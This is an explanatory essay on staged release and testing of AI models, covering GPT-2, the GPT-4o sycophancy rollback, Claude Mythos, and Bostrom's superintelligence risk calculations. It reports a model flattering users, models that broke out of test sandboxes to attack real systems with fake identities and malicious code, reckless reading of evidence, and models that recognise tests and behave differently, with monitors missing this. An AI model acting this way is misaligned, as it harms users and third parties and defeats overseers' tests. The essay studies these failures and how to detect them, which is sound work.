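Waymo and Nolla each started with a few users and planned to add more. In 2019 OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, instead released weaker versions of a model before the full one. The model, GPT-2, wrote fairly convincing English by predicting one word after another. OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse and spam. It published a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February, then 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the pauses allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

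In those nine months, researchers found that readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest, so the last step added little danger from more believable text. A research centre on terrorism showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a useful detector would need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. If 1 in 100 posts on a website is machine-written and a detector errs 5 per cent of the time on both human and machine text, then out of 10,000 posts it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495.

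In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This was weak evidence of safety, because people ran GPT-2 on their own computers, where OpenAI could not monitor them. OpenAI also could not have withdrawn a version once people had copied it. More than five other groups had replicated GPT-2 by August, so a longer delay would probably have achieved little. MIT Technology Review reports that some researchers considered the staged release a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

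### Four checks and a warning

ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers, so the company can observe how people use it and replace a faulty version within a day or so. In April 2025, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That month the company updated GPT-4o, the default model for most of them. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of being honest or helpful. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

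OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check before release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report some of the results in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Sets of test questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
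| Expert spot checks | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged its behaviour | Some felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Trial on a small share of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users liked it and were likelier to return daily |

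None of these checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems but had not made that research part of its release process. A researcher had described the danger in 2021, the rival company Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI had published guidelines against flattery by its models, so this was not ignorance in the European Environment Agency's sense.

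Accounts differ on how clear the staff's warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users. They cite three employees who said the team set up a discussion channel about sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the trial had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". Lambert (2025) observes in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that AI researchers are used to trusting measurements over gut feelings. Testers presumably sometimes dislike a model for no good reason, so a company can't cancel every update that feels odd to somebody. But ChatGPT already worked, so delaying the update for a week to write a test for sycophancy would have done little harm.

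The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained at once. When one asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) mention more frightening complaints, including that ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking their medication, in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

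The earlier version, from late March, was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further and lose improvements in maths, science and coding. It made GPT-5, a less flattering model, the default in August.

### Why the users' approval was misleading

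OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several scoring systems called reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its primary signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. A user describes a bad business plan. The primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users' ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the candid answer leads by

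(1 − *w*)(0.8 − 0.6) + *w*(0.5 − 0.9) = 0.2 − 0.6*w*.

The candid answer scores higher overall as long as *w* is below one third. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though the candid answer still scores higher on the primary signal.

The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. The company suspects that together they made the model sycophantic, and it found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

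The trial on users then repeated the mistake made in training. It relied on ratings and return visits, and flattery raises both. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident that the update was an improvement. If 55 per cent of users prefer the flattering version, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 users and about 1 point with 10,000. The chance of missing the harm, *m* in the pilot formula, stays close to 1 however many people take part.

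A stage of deployment provides no information about a harm that nobody measures during it. The Camel test, in which doctors examined smokers' throats for a month, had the same problem. The GPT-4o trial was worse than uninformative, because the harm improved the score.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when user figures look good, and to try some updates on volunteers first. It still has the same commercial incentives. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. Lambert thinks the April update was an honest mistake and says that people who train chatbot behaviour at the leading companies are not trying to keep users hooked. That may well be true, but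 a company that picks the version people return to most can end up with a flattering one without intending to.

### What is known about harm to vulnerable users

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with various versions of ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. OpenAI had not noticed the scale of the problem because its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for distress. Some employees had worried about emotionally vulnerable users since 2020, when people were falling in love with chatbots that another company had built on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the harm had been foreseen.

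The fifty cases do not show how common such crises are or whether the chatbot caused them. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users, which would be about 560,000 people. Another 0.15 per cent showed signs of strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. But many people have psychotic episodes without using a chatbot, so, as with the first 15 reports about RotaShield, nobody can interpret these numbers without knowing how many cases would have occurred anyway.

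OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may have turned to the chatbot more. Fisher raised a similar objection about smoking.

A controlled trial could separate these explanations, and OpenAI has enough users to run one. Suppose an update raised the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 7 to 9 in 10,000. By the formula used for RotaShield, a trial would need about 310,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A vaccine maker would struggle to enrol that many infants, but the two groups together would be about 1 in 800 of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025. If the company could reliably recognise the signs in conversations and ran the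 trial long enough for them to appear, it could probably detect even a fairly rare psychological harm before general release.

The lawsuits allege much more than this research shows. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI, and by November the company faced five wrongful-death suits. Raine had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before the update, so withdrawing the update could not have removed whatever danger the earlier versions posed. After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, a failure that tests with short exchanges would miss.

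More suits followed in 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes one in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports a claim by a man with bipolar disorder that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports the parents' claim that ChatGPT helped their daughter stop taking her medicine before she died.

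Eight state attorneys general also filed coordinated suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the claims resemble ones the states had recently settled with Meta.

These are all allegations, and OpenAI disputes its liability in at least some cases. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Courts can order companies to hand over internal records, so the suits may produce better evidence than outside researchers have been able to get.

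### The evaluation gap

The GPT-4o update is an example of the evaluation gap, which means that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky an AI system will be in practice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to write, uses this term and gives three reasons for the gap.

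First, many tests do not measure what they are supposed to. For instance, a model can often answer multiple-choice questions through shortcuts, which makes it appear more capable than it is. Models can also do worse in a test than elsewhere, or behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

Second, even a valid test score may not predict how a model behaves in real use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. This nearly reproduces the GPT-4o failure in a laboratory. Another study, of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, found that models with strong scores still gave some unsafe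 or ambiguous answers.

Third, nobody can list every use in advance. For example, people have bypassed a model's safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, add that users change their behaviour in response to a system, so even a test that matched real use at release would gradually stop matching it. After the rollback, for example, OpenAI said that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a main concern of its safety work.

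The gap creates what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma for governments. They may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act early, and may leave people exposed to harm if they wait. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, except that AI models now change so fast that evidence about one version may arrive after another has replaced it.

### One conversation in a million

Some failures are too rare for any ordinary test, even when the testers know what to look for. Suppose a chatbot fails dangerously in one conversation per million, and a billion people each have one conversation a day. There will be about 1,000 failures a day, or 365,000 a year. A test of 10,000 conversations has only a 1 per cent chance of including one:

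1 − 0.999999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01.

For a 95 per cent chance, the developer would need about 3 million conversations and a reliable way to spot the failure among them.

Jones and colleagues forecast from a small test, which can reduce the number of conversations needed. They can often calculate a query's chance of drawing a dangerous answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, without waiting for the answer to appear. If the chance for the most dangerous query in a set is written as 10⁻ᵏ, the straight line they found means that *k* shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the invented example below, a developer measures the first two rows, sees *k* fall from 6 to 4, and keeps multiplying by two thirds.

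| Number of queries | *k* | Chance of a dangerous answer to the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.8 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.2 | 1 in 15 |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. The forecast is that a million queries will probably include one that gets a dangerous answer about once in 15 attempts. Even if a million queries each had only a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer would be 63 per cent.

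Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, well short of a billion users. They also assumed that users' questions would resemble the test queries, but OpenAI's experience with personal advice casts doubt on that. They suggest running the forecasts on live queries after release, which would partly correct for any mismatch. But the method would not have helped OpenAI in April 2025, because the flattery was common and a short test for it would probably have found it if somebody had included one.

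A forecast also doesn't show what a rare failure will look like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples of a chosen behaviour before deployment, so that developers can study them. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples answers from the model until some show the behaviour and then trains a copy of the model on those answers. If the behaviour appears once in a million answers, the baseline needs about a million samples to find each example.

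### Reports from users

Since tests will miss some harms, several researchers want something like the monitoring that caught RotaShield. The public complaints about GPT-4o worked as an informal version of it. Dai and colleagues point out that this depended on luck, because the flattery affected nearly everyone and made for funny posts. Complaints about a fault that harms a small group in an unremarkable way will not spread on social media.

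They propose a permanent reporting system, modelled partly on the American one for vaccines. People would report specific bad experiences with a particular AI system, somebody would combine the reports over time to look for patterns, and certain patterns would trigger action, such as an investigation or a return to an earlier version. The developer, an organisation that uses the product, such as a hospital, or an outside body, such as a government agency, could run it. Existing databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many different systems, so people can't use them to detect that one model has started to fail in a particular way.

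Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, looked for warnings in what people already post online. They used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and it flagged 575,000 as describing harm or distress from AI. Two researchers checked a sample and found that about 30 per cent of the flagged posts had been wrongly flagged. The rest included problems that expert lists tend to overlook, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American, and posts can't show how common a harm is, so the method is better for finding problems than for measuring them.

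A system that relies on complaints can miss sycophancy, because the people harmed may not notice the harm. Parents could see that a vaccinated baby was ill, but someone convinced by a chatbot that they are a genius may be delighted with it. Dai and colleagues would also accept reports from users' families, which should help. However, reports about mental health would contain very private conversations, and pranksters or competitors could submit false reports.

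Vadlamani and colleagues favour continuous statistical checks on deployed systems, which don't depend on anyone complaining. But the harm must first be defined precisely enough to count, and Vadlamani and colleagues concede that researchers often rely on knowing unsafe behaviour when they see it. Complaints and statistical checks could be used in sequence, as they were for RotaShield, when voluntary reports raised the suspicion and hospital records provided the rates.

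Investigators could calculate those rates because they knew how many infants had received the vaccine. To calculate similar rates for AI, an outside body running a reporting system would need developers to disclose how many people used each version of a model and for how long.

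## Claude Mythos: limited release and models that recognise tests

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it chose the first outside users individually, rather than sampling ordinary users as OpenAI had for the GPT-4o update. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. Criminals could use that ability to break into computers, and software makers could use it to repair their products. Anthropic therefore gave software makers access first and kept the model off general sale.

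### A head start for defenders

Anthropic announced the scheme in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million to pay for their use of the model. The company reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone unnoticed for 16 years, although automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times.

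If those five million runs had been independent trials, the rule of three would put the chance of triggering the flaw by accident below about 1 in 1.7 million per run. But a long clean record is poor evidence about deliberate attacks, because an attacker who works out which input triggers a flaw can use it every time.

Anthropic wanted its partners to repair flaws before other people had similar tools, and to share what they learned about handling so many flaws at once. It promised a public report within 90 days. It also planned to develop safeguards to detect and block dangerous requests, and to try them first on a less capable model. It eventually wanted to let everyone use models of this class.

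Most pilots are meant to reveal something about the technology. Glasswing was also meant to make the world safer before general release, because nobody can exploit a flaw once users have installed the repair. Suppose the world's software contains 1,000 serious flaws and the model can find half of them. Criminals who got it first would have 500 to exploit. If defenders go first and repair those 500, criminals with the same model might find almost nothing new, because it would tend to find the same flaws again. But if chance mostly determines which flaws it finds, they would find about 250 of the remaining 500.

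However, the partners were a poor sample for learning about misuse. Apple and Microsoft did not intend to attack anyone with the model, so months of trouble-free use could not show how well the safeguards would work against criminals.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, confirmed much of the jump in ability. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI thinks the attack would take a person 20 hours. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second simulation that no earlier model had solved. With ten attempts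 each, the difference between 3 and 6 could easily be due to chance, but solving the second simulation is better evidence of improvement.

The head start was short. Within about a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed one of the simulations, according to AISI. That summer, the institute estimated that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held for Mythos Preview, open-weight models would catch up with it between August and November 2026, and defenders had until then to prepare.

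Some people suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger for publicity. The software developer Simon Willison disagreed, writing on the day of the announcement that the restriction sounded necessary to him. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. These findings support keeping the model from attackers, who need working exploits. They give less reason to think the head start helps defenders, who mostly need to find flaws, although an exploit can help by proving that a flaw is serious.

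### General release, withdrawal and return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone on 9 June, 63 days after the Glasswing announcement and four weeks before the deadline for the public report. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Glasswing members could use a related model, Claude Mythos 5, which lacked Fable 5's safety classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests), according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic therefore staged this deployment by type of user, with the fewest restrictions for those it trusted most. In October it opened a similar scheme, with three tiers of access, to security professionals who qualify.

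The US government interrupted the general release after three days. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework, under which the government could examine top models for up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The article argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

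Anthropic could withdraw the models quickly because it ran them on computers it controlled, which OpenAI could not have done with GPT-2. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about its framework. While the framework stays secret, outsiders cannot tell what evidence would lead officials to hold back the next model or allow its release.

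### The test that reached real people

In late July, AISI was testing how well seven models could attack simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs, a model went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 in 9 of its 43 runs and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

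The test conditions were unusually permissive. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It did not tell them to leave real people alone. Some runs also had faulty instructions that seemed to leave no permitted way to finish the task, though Mythos 5 misbehaved in some runs without this fault too. Its rate of 9 in 43 (21 per cent) therefore does not show how often it would misbehave in ordinary use. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left messages and materials online that later agents found and used.

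AISI had allowed internet access for earlier models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Waymo's software updates had raised the same problem. General security monitoring caught the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October, with monitoring during each run and tighter limits on internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

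Anthropic had found similar incidents in its own records. Its September report (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but the partner's set-up allowed it by mistake. In one case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

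Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of behaviour this bad. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. In April Anthropic had rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low. It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring and evaluation, and warned that this level of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. In June its published assessment of Mythos 5 rated the model's behaviour as slightly worse than Mythos Preview's but better than that of nearly all earlier Claude models.

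### What the investigators concluded

Anthropic at first attributed its own incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. By September it regretted making such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own account. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, changing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the preceding events, were much more likely to identify the systems as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue and was reckless in pursuing its task.

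AISI's investigators reached a similar view of the July test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did some of the same things to a lesser extent.

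In a separate analysis of the July test, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*, reports the company's hypothesis of "momentum", in which the model treats its own earlier steps as a sign that somebody has approved what it is doing. If this is right, short tests will tend to miss the problem. Anthropic's own incidents developed over runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours.

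Later models did much better. The table covers two Anthropic tests, one simulating the Mythos 5 incident from the September report and one run in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). The sandbox results come from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

| Behaviour in Anthropic's tests | Mythos 5 | Later models |
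|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in the recreated incident | about 80 per cent | about 30 per cent (Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1) |
| Use of credentials or files from outside the sandbox | 39 per cent | 3.3 per cent (Opus 5.5), 3.1 per cent (Mythos 5.2) |

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training contributed to this improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test.

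### Why more tests may add little

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested. When governments were first writing rules for AI, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, warned in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that a sufficiently advanced model might notice a test and adjust its behaviour to hide dangerous abilities or aims. Evaluation awareness is one cause of the evaluation gap, and it matters most in tests of what a model will do rather than what it can do. AISI says that measuring a model's willingness to misbehave is a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring its abilities.

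A little algebra shows when awareness makes tests misleading. Suppose that a model misbehaves at rate *g* when it suspects a test and at rate *h* when it does not. Let it suspect a test in a share *t* of test cases and a share *v* of real ones. The rate of misbehaviour in tests is then *tg* + (1 − *t*)*h*, and the rate in real use is *vg* + (1 − *v*)*h*. Subtracting one from the other gives

rate in use − rate in tests = (*t* − *v*)(*h* − *g*).

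Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects it is being tested, but misbehaves 10 per cent of the time otherwise. If it has this suspicion in 96 per cent of tests but only 20 per cent of real tasks, it will misbehave in 0.4 per cent of tests and 8 per cent of real tasks. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would measure the 0.4 per cent rate more precisely but would not reveal the 8 per cent rate.

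The rule of three also gives a weaker limit here. A clean record in 1,000 tests would normally put the true rate below 0.3 per cent. If the model suspected a test in all but 40 of them, only those 40 show how it behaves otherwise, and the limit rises to 3/40, or 7.5 per cent.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-release testing, a version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96 per cent of cases. Anthropic found that the model mentioned this possibility more often than the company's other recent models, and acknowledged that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

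The fall in misbehaviour in Anthropic's sandbox test, from 39 per cent for Mythos 5 to 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2, does not by itself prove that the newer model is safer. In the worst case, all of Mythos 5.2's misbehaviour came from the few scenarios it took to be real. If those were 4 per cent of the total, it would have misbehaved in about 78 per cent of them, twice Mythos 5's overall rate. This is not an estimate, because the 4 and 3.1 per cent figures come from different tests, and a model that considers the possibility of a test may not believe it or change its behaviour.

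Other evidence suggests that at least some of the improvement in recent models is real. Anthropic found that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of the training. The additional training is therefore a plausible cause of the better behaviour, although a model might recognise this kind of test too.

In the July incidents, suspicion of a test had the opposite effect. Mythos 5 attacked while its reasoning described the targets as simulated, so *g* may have been higher than *h*, and such tests could exaggerate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. This seems right, because Mythos 5 mistook real people for simulated ones, and a successful attack would still have harmed them.

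### What developers are doing about it

Developers can try to shrink either factor in the formula. Tests that resemble real use bring *t* closer to *v*, and training a model to behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test brings *g* closer to *h*. OpenAI also reports that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that test environments need realistic data and realistic responses from software tools, because inconsistencies can reveal that the model is being tested.

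Anthropic has added tests based on its incidents, including a task with no permitted solution, but it still describes building tests that represent real use as an open research problem. It gives this as one reason to slow frontier development, and has since delayed some of its own work. AISI's experience also suggests a limit to how realistic tests can safely be. Its July test was realistic partly because it used the real internet, which also put strangers at risk. Evaluators face a milder version of the problem physicists had in 1942, when they could not safely test whether a bomb would ignite the air.

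The alternative is to watch models at work. OpenAI monitors them during training and while its own staff use them, and has AI agents search for misbehaviour. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents it described in September. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But other monitors, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's reasoning that the setting was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

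Outside testing also depends on the developer's cooperation. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released the model without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. AISI's riskiest cyber tests were on hold at the time, which may be partly why. Even so, outsiders lost a chance to check whether Mythos 5.1 still had the faults of Mythos 5.

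### A release that testing did stop

Safety tests sometimes reveal enough to stop a release, even when models can recognise them. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal as reporting that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. AISI reported on 28 September that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models had.

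After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release, and it did so with GPT-6.1 Astra. Evaluation awareness does not undermine that decision much. If the model sometimes behaved well because it suspected a test, its real faults were worse than the measured ones. It might instead have misbehaved because it thought it was in a simulation, but that could also happen in real use, since Mythos 5 had already mistaken the real internet for a simulation.

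The delay did little harm even if the alarm was false. Unlike the families who lost RotaShield, OpenAI's customers could use its earlier models instead, and GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor, came out in November. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases, so the harm from delay could grow if many models fail to meet them.

GPT-6.2 Astra's release is harder to interpret. OpenAI may have corrected the faults that stopped the previous model's release, or the new model may be better at recognising the tests that exposed them. Either could produce good results on the same tests.

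## Calculating an acceptable risk for superintelligence

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because the faulty model was still on the company's own computers. A superintelligence would be an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. If one turned against people after launch, its makers might be unable to switch it off, and a pilot would then fail to contain the damage. Several writers have therefore tried to calculate in advance how large a risk of catastrophe the benefits of superintelligence could justify.

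### Surgery or Russian roulette

Opponents of building superintelligence sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) objects that this comparison assumes it would be safe not to build it. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, which a superintelligence might learn to cure. Bostrom instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation.

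The paper considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. Bostrom estimates that these people have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent of people would die each year, and life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching now, compared with never launching, increases life expectancy if

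(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

The limit is this high because the assumed gain is so large. If success added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

The acceptable risk also falls if people care less about the distant future. Suppose that each year of delay makes a year of life worth 3 per cent less, which is a modest and fairly ordinary assumption. With a yearly death rate of *m*, a life is then worth 1/(*m* + 0.03) years. This is 18.2 years at today's death rate of 0.025 and 32.6 years after a successful launch, so the limit is 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44 per cent, compared with 97 per cent without discounting.

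In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom told a critic that it would be misleading to call a 97 per cent risk "acceptable". The figure is only the risk above which launching no longer increases life expectancy. But Bostrom's table of these limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

### When to launch

People may also be able to wait while researchers make the system safer. A simplified version of Bostrom's calculation shows how long that would be worthwhile. Let *m* be the yearly rate at which people die of ordinary causes, so that a typical person has a chance e^(−*mt*) of living another *t* years. Let *P*(*t*) be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens then, and let safety research reduce it at a rate *r*, so that *P*(*t*) = *P*(0)e^(−*rt*). The chance that this person lives to see a successful launch is

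e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *P*(*t*)).

Waiting slightly longer reduces this chance at the rate *m*(1 − *P*), because some people die who would have survived the launch. It also increases the chance at the rate *rP*, because the launch becomes safer. The best moment to launch is when the two are equal:

*rP* = *m*(1 − *P*), or *P* = *m*/(*m* + *r*).

If the risk is already below this level, waiting does more harm than good to people now alive. The table uses a starting risk of 50 per cent and *m* = 0.025, which matches 40 years of remaining life.

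| Rate of safety progress, *r* | Risk at which to launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 56 per cent | None |
| 0.05 | 33 per cent | 8.1 years |
| 0.1 | 20 per cent | 9.2 years |
| 0.2 | 11 per cent | 7.5 years |
| 0.9 | 2.7 per cent | 3.2 years |

Both fast and slow progress favour an early launch, while intermediate rates lead to the longest waits. If progress is fast, the risk becomes small within a few years, and waiting longer gains little. If it is slow, people die while the launch hardly gets any safer. At *r* = 0.02, a year of waiting reduces the risk from 50 to 49 per cent, but 2.5 per cent of people die in the meantime.

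Bostrom's full calculation also counts the years people live before the launch, which makes little difference. These are some of the results, with progress given as the share of the remaining risk that research removes each year. (A cut of 50 per cent a year corresponds to *r* = 0.69, and 90 per cent to *r* = 2.3.)

| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
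| 1 per cent | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10 per cent | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
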